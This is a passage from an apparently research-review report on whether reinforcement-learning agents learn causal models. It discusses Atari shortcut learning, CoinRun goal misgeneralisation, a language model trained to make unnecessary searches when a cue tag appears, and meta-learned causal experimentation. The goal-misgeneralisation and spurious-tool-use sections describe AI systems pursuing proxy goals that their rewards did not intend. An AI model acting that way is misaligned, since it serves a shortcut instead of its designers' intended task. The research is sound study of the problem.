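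The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they could not show how the agent used it. An agent that aims away from the opponent and one that uses the opponent to locate the ball would both depend on the same pixels.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that only changing the environment can explicitly expose such a shortcut in a black-box network. This seems broadly right, although in Pong a readable decision tree first raised suspicion of a shortcut.

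### Simplified versions of Atari games

Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures across many Atari games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains over 224 variants of more than 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so they create variants by overwriting values in memory as the game runs. For example, the program makes the Pong opponent stop after returning the ball by repeatedly restoring its previous vertical position while the ball travels towards the agent.

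Most variants make the game easier. Failure at an easier version suggests that the agent learned something other than the intended task, whereas an agent that fails at a harder version may only lack the skill. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variant stops all the cars. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, one variant lines up the blocks and keeps them still.

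The team tested six model-free algorithms, including the widely used DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Every algorithm scored markedly lower over about 30 variants of 17 games. On 15 games with one variant each, IMPALA lost more than half its score on ten, and the other algorithms generally lost more.

For comparison, 128 people each practised one of these 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variant for 15 minutes each. Scores rose from the original to the variant in 13 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars but awards more points per robbery, and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changes the maze.

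The contrast is less stark than the title suggests. The team chose these 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison shows that such variants exist but not how common they are. IMPALA also stayed above human level on average over the broader set, despite its losses. People also have an advantage in Freeway because they already know that stationary cars are harmless.

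Agents that receive objects instead of pixels did somewhat better. SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, and colour changes hardly affected object-based agents. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses.

A newer result suggests that some of these losses come from how the agent receives positions. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave agents each object's position relative to the player instead of its position on the screen. An agent then needs to learn only once to move right when the item it wants is on its right, instead of learning this separately for every part of the screen. On HackAtari variants, a transformer with relative positions lost 4% of its score, while the same network with absolute positions lost 30%.

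A person has to choose the object to measure from, usually the player, but doesn't have to identify a shortcut. But we can't expect the method to remove every shortcut. In Pong, the opponent's height is still correlated with the ball's height when both are measured relative to the agent's paddle.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) later introduced rewrites of more than 45 Atari games that let researchers edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of them again tended to do worse on modified versions. An agent can complete 100 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to try many modifications and look for unsuspected shortcuts.

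### Other reasons for a drop in score

An agent that fails on an altered game may still have a causal model of it. The change could, for instance, have disrupted the agent's perception. A screen with only one paddle is unlike anything a Pong agent saw in training, and the early layers of its network might process it badly. A theorem discussed later in this report derives causal knowledge from robustness, but it doesn't imply that an agent without that robustness has no causal knowledge.

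*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate poor perception from poor decisions. It divides the network into an encoder, which extracts features from the image, and a decision part, which chooses actions from those features. It then compares the original agent's score in the altered environment with the scores there after retraining only the decision part and after retraining everything.

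decision regret = score with the decision part retrained − original score

recognition regret = score with everything retrained − score with the decision part retrained

If retraining the decision part is enough, the encoder was already extracting the necessary information. If it isn't, the features themselves are inadequate.

In one experiment, an agent had to fetch a key and go through a door at one of three positions. During training, the colour of the key and door revealed the position, but in the test both were always grey. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, the agent lost 0.91, and retraining the decision part recovered 0.65 of that on average, though the split varied considerably between runs. When false doors hid the true position, so that the agent could use only colour, it lost 0.84 and retraining the decision part recovered only 0.23.

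They also made a version of Pong that always unfolded in the same way, with a bar at the top that counted the frames. An agent could win by timing its moves from the bar alone. An agent that saw both the bar and the game lost 0.655 when the game started from an unfamiliar state, and retraining the decision part recovered 0.652. An agent that never saw the bar lost almost nothing. The features of the agent that saw the bar therefore contained what it needed to play properly, but its decision part had not learned to use them in a way that worked from unfamiliar states.

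Disrupted perception probably doesn't explain the original Pong result, because SCoBots, which receive coordinates instead of pixels, also failed. Blüml and colleagues report that scores also fell when the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving. For most other Atari games, the main evidence for a shortcut is the drop in scores, so the conclusion is less certain.

No test can remove this doubt completely, because separating two features that always went together shows the agent something new. Looking at how the agent fails helps. An agent that tracks the opponent's paddle should line up with it even after the paddle stops and the ball goes elsewhere. A fall to random-level scores is consistent with this behaviour but doesn't establish it.

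A score can also drop because the variant removes something that brought reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. One HackAtari variant deactivates the monkeys, which removes both the threat they pose and that source of points. An agent that loses its score there may have learned correctly what the game rewarded, though its designers had hoped it would learn to climb.

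### Correlations that an agent creates for itself

An agent can also fail because it has settled into a routine. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, used a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals gives a reward. The agent can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can choose the goal from its location alone. They then added a patch of ice that made agents slip from one path to the other, and the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

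This correlation comes from the agent's behaviour as it becomes regular, not from the environment, which is why Suau and colleagues call the problem policy confounding. An agent that moves at random can be on either path after either signal, so its location is a poor predictor of the goal. Exploration early in training may break a correlation that returns once the policy settles.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses the do-operator to describe the problem in a corridor where an agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. While the agent follows its usual route, being near the door predicts a reward, because the agent always has the key by then. If someone places the agent near the door, an intervention written do(location), it may not have the key, and reaching the door then earns nothing.

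Suau's remedy is to train with the advantage, which measures how much better an outcome is than the average outcome in situations that the agent treats as the same. For a state s and action a, it can be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here Φ(s) is the agent's simplified description of the state, such as the agent's location alone. P is the share of cases with that description in which this exact state and action occur, Q is their expected return, and Q̃ is the average return of the other cases.

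Suppose the agent has the key in 99 of every 100 visits to a location and always moves towards the door. Its return is 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the advantage is 0.01 with the key and −0.99 without it. The rare case has a large effect on training, which discourages the agent from ignoring the key. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with departures from their usual routes, while agents trained with plain Q-values did not.

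This remedy doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but the rare cases have to occur during training, and in Pong they seldom do. PPO also normally uses advantages, and PPO agents failed both in Pong and on the ice, so advantages alone don't reliably prevent agents from relying on shortcuts. Suau finds that details such as batch size strongly affect what the agent learns.

### CoinRun and the cause of reward

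In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

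Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Under new conditions, an agent keeps its abilities but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The distinction corresponds roughly to the difference between knowing how the environment works and knowing what brings reward. The CoinRun agent could still handle the effects of running and jumping, but it had misjudged what caused the reward.

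The experiment supports the second part of this description better than the first. Moving the coin intervened directly on the cause of reward, and the agents' behaviour hardly changed. Gravity and the way enemies move stayed the same, so the agents needed only the skills that had already worked in thousands of similar levels. Those skills could come from a model of what each action does or from a large set of learned reactions.

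Simply counting coins could have hidden the problem. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a moved coin, because the coin was often in its path. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect that the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agent had learned to pursue. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far.

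The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. Importance maps of the critic highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but it took a comparison of images with and without a coin to show that removing the coin made no difference.

Agents in other games made related mistakes:

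- After training in mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line, an agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour.
- In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests bring reward, an agent trained with few keys went on collecting keys when there were more than it could use. Keys really do help to cause the reward in this game, but only while there are chests left to open.

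The most direct remedy for CoinRun is to vary where the coin appears in training. Placing it at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. A similar approach worked less easily in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, because the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region. In each case, someone had to suspect that location was the shortcut before they could vary it.

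*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more general training objective. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, and all levels offer the same reward. A policy that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so ordinary training provides little incentive to correct it. Minimax expected regret instead scores a policy by the situation in which it falls furthest short of the best possible policy, so the rare level counts in full. The paper proves that policies that approximately achieve this objective are robust to goal misgeneralisation, whereas policies that approximately maximise average reward may not be. The designer doesn't have to identify the shortcut, but the training environment must be able to produce levels that expose it.

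Another method, ACE, continues to learn in the changed levels without rewards. In the 2023 replication, an ACE agent turned back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level. ACE doesn't require a label for the shortcut, but it does require access to levels where the coin is not at the end.

### A language model that searches because of a tag

Language models trained to use tools can learn such shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the maths. Its reward depended only on the final answer.

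In each training run, the team added one cue to all questions of one type. For example, the factual questions might carry a tag that looked like a web index entry. The tag gave no information about whether a search was necessary, but in training it appeared only on questions where searching usually helped.

The team gave the model each maths problem with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. This intervenes on the cue while holding the problem fixed. The table shows how often the model searched, as a percentage, on two sets of maths problems.

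| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Two controls make it unlikely that the cues simply confused the model. Before training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of the maths problems with a cue. After training on questions without cues, it searched on 1.5 to 3.9% of them. The model also made the specific mistake expected if it had learned to link the cue with searching, which makes this evidence more informative than a fall in a game score.

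The reward did little to discourage these searches, because the model could ignore the results and still answer correctly. With the web-index tag, it searched on 40% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the tag. A developer who checked only the answers could easily have missed the searches. The instruction about answer tags reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

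Code-like cues had no comparable effect when the team added them to the maths problems and then tested for unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never learned the maths task well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. On this view, a cue can only trigger a habit the model has already formed.

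The cue's meaning also seems to matter. When the team put code-like cues on the factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The competence explanation is plausible, but it rests on one task the model learned and one it didn't, with a single short training run for each condition.

The shortcut also depended on what share of the cued training examples were search questions. For the instruction about answer tags, the increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all of them were and 11.7 points when 80% were. The increase vanished at 70% and stayed near 2 points or below at lower shares. The model therefore learned the shortcut even when 20% of the cued examples contradicted it, whereas moving the coin in 2% of levels helped greatly in CoinRun, so the proportion of counterexamples needed evidently varies between settings.

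To fix this, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. The cue then changed the search rate on maths problems by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on these problems held up. The method works without anyone identifying the cue, but someone has to define what makes a tool call necessary, and the judge has to recognise it. Both are fairly easy for a web search during a maths problem, but would be much harder for a single paddle movement in Pong.

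## A recurrent agent trained to experiment on causal graphs

Most of the shortcuts in the previous section persisted because the same features occurred together throughout training. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) removed that regularity by giving an agent a new causal graph in every episode. To score well, the agent had to find out within a few steps how the current graph worked. It had no component for causal reasoning and learned by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning.

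### Learning within an episode

The method, meta-reinforcement learning, combines two kinds of learning. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights over millions of steps. In the inner loop, the agent learns within a single episode without any change to the weights, so it needs a recurrent network, whose activations can store what it has seen so far.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a prediction task. A biologist has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The biologist also knows that species averages vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayesian inference combines this background knowledge with the measurements and gives a prediction of 13.8 cm, a little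 below the sample average of 14.3 cm because species that large are uncommon.

Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict lengths for one simulated insect species after another. Its predictions came to closely resemble those of exact Bayesian inference, although nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it. After training, it could handle a new species without changing its weights, which held what was true of insects in general. Its activations held what it had seen of the current species.

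In the reinforcement-learning version, the network also chooses actions and receives its previous action and reward as inputs. It can therefore learn what information to gather as well as what to conclude from it. Dasgupta and colleagues used a 192-unit LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and froze its weights before testing.

### The causal-graph quiz

Each episode uses a graph of five variables, or nodes. An arrow between two nodes has a weight of 1 or −1, and a weight of 0 means there is no arrow. Each node's value is the weighted sum of its parents' values plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

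Xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ Xⱼ + εᵢ

Arrows run only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes, which rules out loops and leaves ten possible arrows. With three weights for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible graphs. The team reserved 408 for testing, made up of 12 random graphs and every graph that differed from one of the 12 only in how its nodes were numbered. The agent never sees the first node, which has no parents and can act as a hidden confounder.

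The agent spends the first four steps gathering information. In the interventional version of the task, it picks one of the four visible nodes at each step, the environment sets that node to 5, and the agent sees the resulting values. In the fifth step, the quiz, the environment sets a random visible node to −5 and indicates which one. The agent then picks a node and receives that node's value as its reward. It gets no reward in the earlier steps, and a penalty of 10 if it tries to answer during them.

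Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four visible nodes is at −5 and the others average zero. Avoiding the −5 node raises the average to about 0. Two agents without memory did no better than this, averaging −1.247 and 0.080. An agent that earns clearly more than zero must be using what it saw earlier in the episode.

The following graph shows how associative and causal answers can differ. The hidden node has no arrows here, and the quiz sets B to −5.

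| Node | Equation, leaving out noise | Expected value if B happens to be −5 | Expected value if someone sets B to −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| B | A | −5 | −5 |
| C | −A | 2.5 | 0 |
| D | A − B − C | 0 | 5 |

Setting B to −5 from outside provides no evidence about A, so A and C stay near 0 while D rises to about 5. If B had instead been observed at −5, the best guess would be that half of this came from A and half from B's own noise, since both vary equally. A would then be about −2.5 and C about 2.5, and together they would cancel B's effect on D. Someone who reasons from correlations therefore picks C and earns about 0, while someone who reasons causally picks D and earns about 5.

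### Results at three levels

Dasgupta and colleagues ran three experiments, which correspond roughly to the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. They trained eight copies of each agent and tested them on all 408 held-out graphs, with each of the four visible nodes as the quiz node.

In the first experiment, the agent could not intervene while gathering information. When it picked a node, it saw a case in which that node happened to be 5, so the values of the node's parents also tended to be unusual. As a baseline, the team calculated the best possible purely associative strategy, which uses the exact joint distribution of the nodes to pick the one with the highest expected value given that the quiz node is −5.

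The agent earned significantly more than this baseline (p = 6×10⁻⁵), even though it had seen only four cases. It did better only when the quiz node had a parent. Causal reasoning should produce this pattern, because intervening on a node without parents removes no arrows from the graph.

In the second experiment, the agent could actually set nodes to 5. It did only marginally better overall than the first agent (p = 0.06), but clearly better when a hidden parent confounded the quiz node with another node (p = 10⁻⁵), because observations alone are generally not enough in such cases.

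The third experiment tested counterfactual reasoning. In the quiz, the environment reused the noise from the last information step, so the agent had to work out what would have happened in that step under a different intervention. Suppose neither intervention affects two of the nodes, whose values in that step were 0.12 and −0.07. With fresh noise they would have the same expected value in the quiz, but with the reused noise the first will again be higher.

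This agent earned more reward than the one in the second experiment (p = 2×10⁻⁵), but only in episodes where the noise determined which node had the highest value. The possible gains were small, since the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the interventions set nodes to 5 or −5.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied the reuse of noise separately. They gave networks several examples of y = βx + u, where u is noise, and asked what y would have been in one example if x had been x′. The correct answer keeps that example's noise:

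y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

An LSTM, two other recurrent networks and a transformer all learned to do this, and the transformer needed the fewest examples. Recurrent networks can therefore learn this step in a quite different task, although Miller and colleagues trained theirs on the correct answers instead of rewards.

In all three of Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned to choose which nodes to examine earned significantly more reward than agents that examined random nodes. They also did better on six-node graphs, of which there are about 14 million, and on graphs with quadratic effects.

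### Simpler strategies that could explain the scores

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to perform do-calculus, Pearl's rules for deriving the effects of interventions from observations. The scores show that the agents went beyond association, but strategies simpler than do-calculus could explain much of the result.

In the second experiment, an agent could set each visible node to 5 once and remember the results. When the quiz sets a node to −5, the agent only has to recall the step in which that node was 5 and pick whichever node was lowest. This works because the effects are linear, so reversing the sign of an intervention reverses the sign of its effects. In the graph above, setting B to 5 would lower D to −5, so D is the right answer when the quiz sets B to −5. The quiz used −5 so that agents could not simply memorise results, but flipping a sign is hardly more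 difficult. An agent that did this would know what each intervention does without having to know which arrows carry the effect.

The trick fails in the first experiment because the remembered cases there mix a node's effects with clues about its causes. But arrows never run from higher-numbered nodes to lower-numbered ones, so an agent can learn over many episodes that the quiz node doesn't affect nodes numbered below it. This rule alone would correct some of the associative baseline's mistakes, but only when the quiz node has a parent, and those are the same cases in which the agent did better.

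The agent therefore never had to discover which way an arrow pointed, only whether it existed and what its sign was, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent could work out an arrow's direction from data. People use similar clues to tell causes from effects, including the order of events in time, according to *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025).

The advantage of chosen over random interventions can also be explained without assuming that the agent adapts to the graph. With four steps and four visible nodes, the obvious plan is to set each node once, which random choice does in only 4!/4⁴, or about 9%, of episodes. Setting the nodes in the same order every time would therefore beat random choice.

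Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022), in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, looked at which experiments a similar LSTM agent chose when it was rewarded for drawing the correct graph. In one test, X₀ either caused both X₁ and X₂ directly, or caused X₁, which caused X₂. The two graphs produce identical observations, and only an intervention on X₁ can distinguish them. The agent intervened on X₁ in all 20 episodes they examined, and it drew the correct graph every time.

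This shows more directly that an agent can learn from reward to pick an informative experiment. But training used the same two graphs throughout, so the agent could have learned to always test X₁. On unfamiliar three-variable graphs, it got 1.28 arrows wrong on average, compared with 2.6 for a version that could not intervene. It made about 17 interventions per episode but none on the second variable, which looks more like a habit than experiments chosen for each graph. Sauter and colleagues suspect that it learned this from the mix of training graphs.

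### Learning which actions are interventions

The agents described so far intervened by naming a variable, which the environment then set. An animal or a robot can only move its body, so it has to discover which movements change which things. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, built an escape room to test whether agents trained with meta-reinforcement learning could do this.

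The room is a five-by-five grid with a button on each of three walls and a door in the fourth. Only one button opens the door, and which one it is changes between episodes. For 20 steps, the agent can only watch as an object bounces around and sometimes hits the buttons. The agent then has 10 steps to move its own block to the correct button and then to the door, which stays open for five steps.

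The agent cannot try every button in ten steps, so it has to use what it has observed. It also cannot copy the object's path, because the object can move diagonally and the agent's block cannot. After about 200,000 episodes of training, an LSTM agent succeeded in a high proportion of episodes.

This partly answers the objection. The agent applied knowledge from events it had not caused to its own actions, and nobody told it which moves would press a button. But the layout never changed, so it could learn the route to each button by trial and error over 200,000 episodes. Within an episode it only had to find out which button mattered. A red signal appeared when the object touched the right one, so remembering where the signal appeared would be enough. Lansdell also points out that the experiment did not test whether the agent could change a chosen object without changing others.

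Another of Lansdell's experiments replaced labelled variables with images. Three blurred, flashing pixels influenced one another either in a chain or in a fork with a delay, and the agent had to identify which. It learned to do so within a few thousand episodes if it could trigger flashes itself or see marks showing which flashes had an outside trigger. When outside triggers occurred without marks, it needed about 50,000 episodes. Without outside triggers, it never learned to tell the two structures apart. An agent can therefore learn to distinguish causal structures without receiving the variables as separate numbers, at least with three variables and two possible structures.

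Data analysts face a related problem when they don't know which variables an intervention changed. *MetaCaDI* (2025) uses meta-learning to infer the changed variables and the causal graph together, and it outperformed existing methods on synthetic data and simulated gene activity. But it analyses existing datasets and doesn't have to learn the effects of its own actions.

### Larger graphs

In most attempts to scale up this approach, the agent earns reward for helping to identify the causal graph rather than for obtaining a good outcome. The causal model is then explicit, so these agents provide only indirect evidence about implicit models, but they do indicate how far learned experimentation can scale.

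In *CORE*, Sauter, Botteghi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to intervene and draw the graph at the same time. The table compares the number of arrows the agents got wrong on unfamiliar graphs with the number they would have got wrong by drawing no arrows.

| Variables | Wrong arrows, *CORE* | Wrong arrows, empty graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 6.20 |
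| 8 | 2.04 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 5.16 | 7.00 |

With ten variables the agent's advantage is fairly small, though it had only 15 samples. Choosing the interventions mattered, since a version that intervened at random got about 2.3 arrows wrong on graphs with four variables. Agents trained on linear effects did about as badly as the empty graph when one cause's effect depended on another cause. The team left hidden confounders to future work, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues included them in their smaller graphs.

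Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to choose interventions, while a separate network inferred the graph. On ten variables, the second network got about 76 entries right in a table of which variable directly affects which after ten interventions chosen by the transformer, and about 72 after random ones. Without further training, the transformer still did better than random on graphs of up to 30 variables, but its advantage shrank as the graphs grew. In a simulation of gene activity with about 74% of the data missing, it beat random choice on ten genes but only matched it on larger graphs.

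These agents learned to experiment because their reward depended on the accuracy of a graph. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) gives an agent extra reward for exploring where its explicit causal graph is uncertain. The quiz agent, by contrast, received no reward for gathering information, and good experiments increased its reward only by improving its final answer. It is therefore better evidence that causal knowledge can arise as a by-product of seeking reward, even though its graphs were smaller.

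These tasks differ from ordinary life in more than the number of variables. In the graph tasks, a designer has already chosen the variables. Lange and Kording stress that people live in an open-ended world, where they encounter unfamiliar things and have to construct new causal models as they go. None of the results above shows an agent choosing its own variables.

### What the network stores

Dasgupta and colleagues did not examine their LSTM's activations, but their test shows that the agent used causal information. The weights were frozen and the graphs were new, so only the activations could carry information about a graph from the first four steps to the quiz. The agent also scored better than one without memory, so that information must have affected its choice. The test does not show what form the information took, which could have been a set of arrows, four remembered results, or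 something else.

The closest evidence on this comes from agents trained on simpler tasks. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) proposes that these agents' recurrent activity acts as a belief state, a summary of how likely each possible situation is given everything the agent has seen.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested a similar idea on tasks such as predicting coin tosses and choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. For slot machines that either pay out or don't, an ideal agent needs to remember only how many times each machine has paid out and how many times it hasn't. The LSTM agents behaved almost exactly like ideal agents. The team then trained small networks to translate between the internal states of the two. Translating the LSTM's state into the ideal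 agent's worked well, but the reverse did not always. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTM also stores irrelevant details, such as the order in which heads and tails came up.

In the slot-machine tasks, even an untrained LSTM's state translated well into the ideal agent's state. A large random recurrent network tends to produce a different pattern of activity for each history, and a flexible enough translator can compute almost anything from those patterns. Anyone who decodes a causal graph from the quiz agent's activations would therefore have to check that the same method fails on an untrained network.

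An agent may also learn to gather information without learning to use it properly. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, built a task with eleven levers. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount reveals which lever gives 5. For example, a reward of 0.3 means it is lever 3. A standard recurrent agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first, but it didn't consistently act on that information.

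Kuo and colleagues then trained the recurrent part of the network only to predict the next observation and reward. They used rewards to train a separate policy, which received the recurrent part's output. This agent learned the best strategy, and its internal state closely matched the ideal belief state. On easier tasks, both kinds of agent performed almost optimally, but the internal state of the one trained to predict still matched the ideal belief state more closely. A near-perfect score on the causal-graph quiz would therefore not by itself show that an agent's activations contained a clear causal graph.

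## Learning to experiment from recorded demonstrations

The agents in the previous section mostly learned to experiment through trial and error, guided by rewards. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a policy could instead learn to experiment by copying recordings of an expert's experiments. They trained their agents by behavioural cloning, so the agents could not act for themselves until the test.

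A learner can receive interventional data passively. If an expert sets a variable and records the result, the recording contains an intervention, whoever later learns from it. As Lampinen and colleagues remark, the data in a scientific paper do not become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. Learning to experiment from recordings is therefore consistent with the rule that observations alone generally can't reveal what an intervention would do.

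### Copying the tests, then using the results

Suppose the recordings cover many causal graphs, and in each one the expert first intervenes on every variable in turn, then uses the results to reach a goal. The argument has three steps:

1. The expert tests the variables in much the same way whatever the graph, so an agent can copy the tests without knowing the graph it faces.
2. By running these tests on an unfamiliar graph, the agent obtains the data it needs to work out that graph.
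3. The expert's later actions depend on the goal and the test results. The agent has seen both, so it can in principle learn by imitation how to choose these actions too.

The second step assumes that the agent can see and set every relevant variable. If some causes work only in combination, the expert also has to test combinations. The argument removes an obstacle only in principle, because a network might copy the tests perfectly and still misuse the results on graphs unlike those in the recordings.

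### A causal link that never appeared in training

Lampinen and colleagues gave the agent a new graph of five variables, A to E, in every episode. Each variable's value was a weighted sum of its parents' values plus noise, and the environment shrank negative totals to a fifth of their size. The agent had five steps for experiments and could set one variable to 4 or −4 in each step. It then had to make a particular variable as high as possible.

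In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could correlate through a common cause. This left 1,277 possible graph structures. In the tests, the agent had to raise E, and the strongest influence on E came through D. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so it could not automatically apply to D what it had learned about the other variables.

The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Because cruder strategies would also have earned something, the team compared its choices with four of them:

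- **Value:** repeat the test that gave the goal variable its highest value.
- **Change:** pick the test that changed the goal variable most, and reverse its sign if the goal variable fell.
- **Total correlation:** fit a separate regression of the goal variable on each other variable, and set the one with the steepest slope.
- **Partial correlation:** do the same with a single regression that includes all the other variables.

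The agent matched the optimal strategy significantly more closely than it matched any of these, both on training graphs and on test graphs.

The cruder strategies can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, ignoring noise, D influences B and B influences E, both with a weight of 1.5. Setting D to 4 raises B to 6 and E to 9, whereas setting B to 4 raises E only to 6, so D is the better choice. But suppose the agent tested D at −4 and B at 4. In the test of D, B's total of −6 shrank to −1.2, and E's total of −1.8 then shrank to −0.36. The test of B changed E far more, so the agent would pick B under both the value and change strategies. Partial correlation also favours B, because D makes no difference to E once the regression holds B constant. To choose D, the agent must account for D's effect passing through B and shrinking twice.

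An agent could have done well on the causal-graph quiz in the previous section by using the change strategy, which is to remember each test and reverse signs. This result partly addresses that doubt, because the change strategy explains this agent's choices less well than the optimal strategy does. However, the scores average over easy and hard cases, and they don't show that the network stores anything like a graph. When the team removed the shrinking of negative values, the simpler strategies came closer to the expert and the agent's advantage over them was smaller.

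Agents earned much less reward if they had no experimental phase or could only watch the variables during it instead of running their own experiments. Agents trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277 generalised less well, and those trained on 195 overfitted and did poorly.

Testing every variable would be impractical in most real problems, so another version of the task had ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert tested only them. When the cue marked combinations that never appeared in the recordings, the agent still tested each marked variable once, left the rest alone, and used the results to earn high rewards. The agent had therefore learned to use the cue to choose its experiments, but it did not have to work out for itself which variables mattered.

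### What explanations add

The odd-one-out environments replaced lists of numbers with images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It first had three trials with a magic wand that could change an object's features. For example, the agent could make one object the only square and pick it up to test whether shape determined the reward. In the final trial, the agent had no wand, and each object was unique in a different feature.

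Agents trained on recordings did as well with unfamiliar combinations of features as with familiar ones. They also handled harder experiments, in which they had to change one object to make another unique, for instance by turning one of two blue objects red. In training, at most two of the three features required such a change to test, but in the evaluation all three did.

After an experiment, the environment gave these agents a sentence explaining the result, and they had to learn to predict both this sentence and the expert's actions. Agents trained without explanations learned and generalised less well.

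Explanations had an even larger effect when the training data were perfectly confounded. In this experiment there was no wand, and the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. It was therefore impossible to tell from the recordings which feature brought the reward, as with the light and the tone in the first section. In the test, each object was unique in only one feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about one feature, such as shape, tended to choose the object that was unique in that feature.

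The explanations thus settled a causal question that the rewards left open, but the agents got the answer from whoever wrote the explanations rather than discovering it themselves. Since the same recordings were compatible with all three choices, a false explanation would presumably have been just as effective.

### Why imitation works here

In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, imitators made mistakes because they relied on the previous action. Lampinen and colleagues' agents also see their previous action, but the expert they imitate tests the variables in order, so during the tests its next action does depend on the previous one. An agent that learns this dependence has learned the expert's actual rule.

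The other danger is a hidden cause of both the recorded actions and the outcome. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, work out what it costs in a simple case. If all effects are linear and the noise is Gaussian, even a model that has learned the recorded statistics perfectly will predict the results of its own actions with a mean squared error of at least

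γ²‖Vμ‖²

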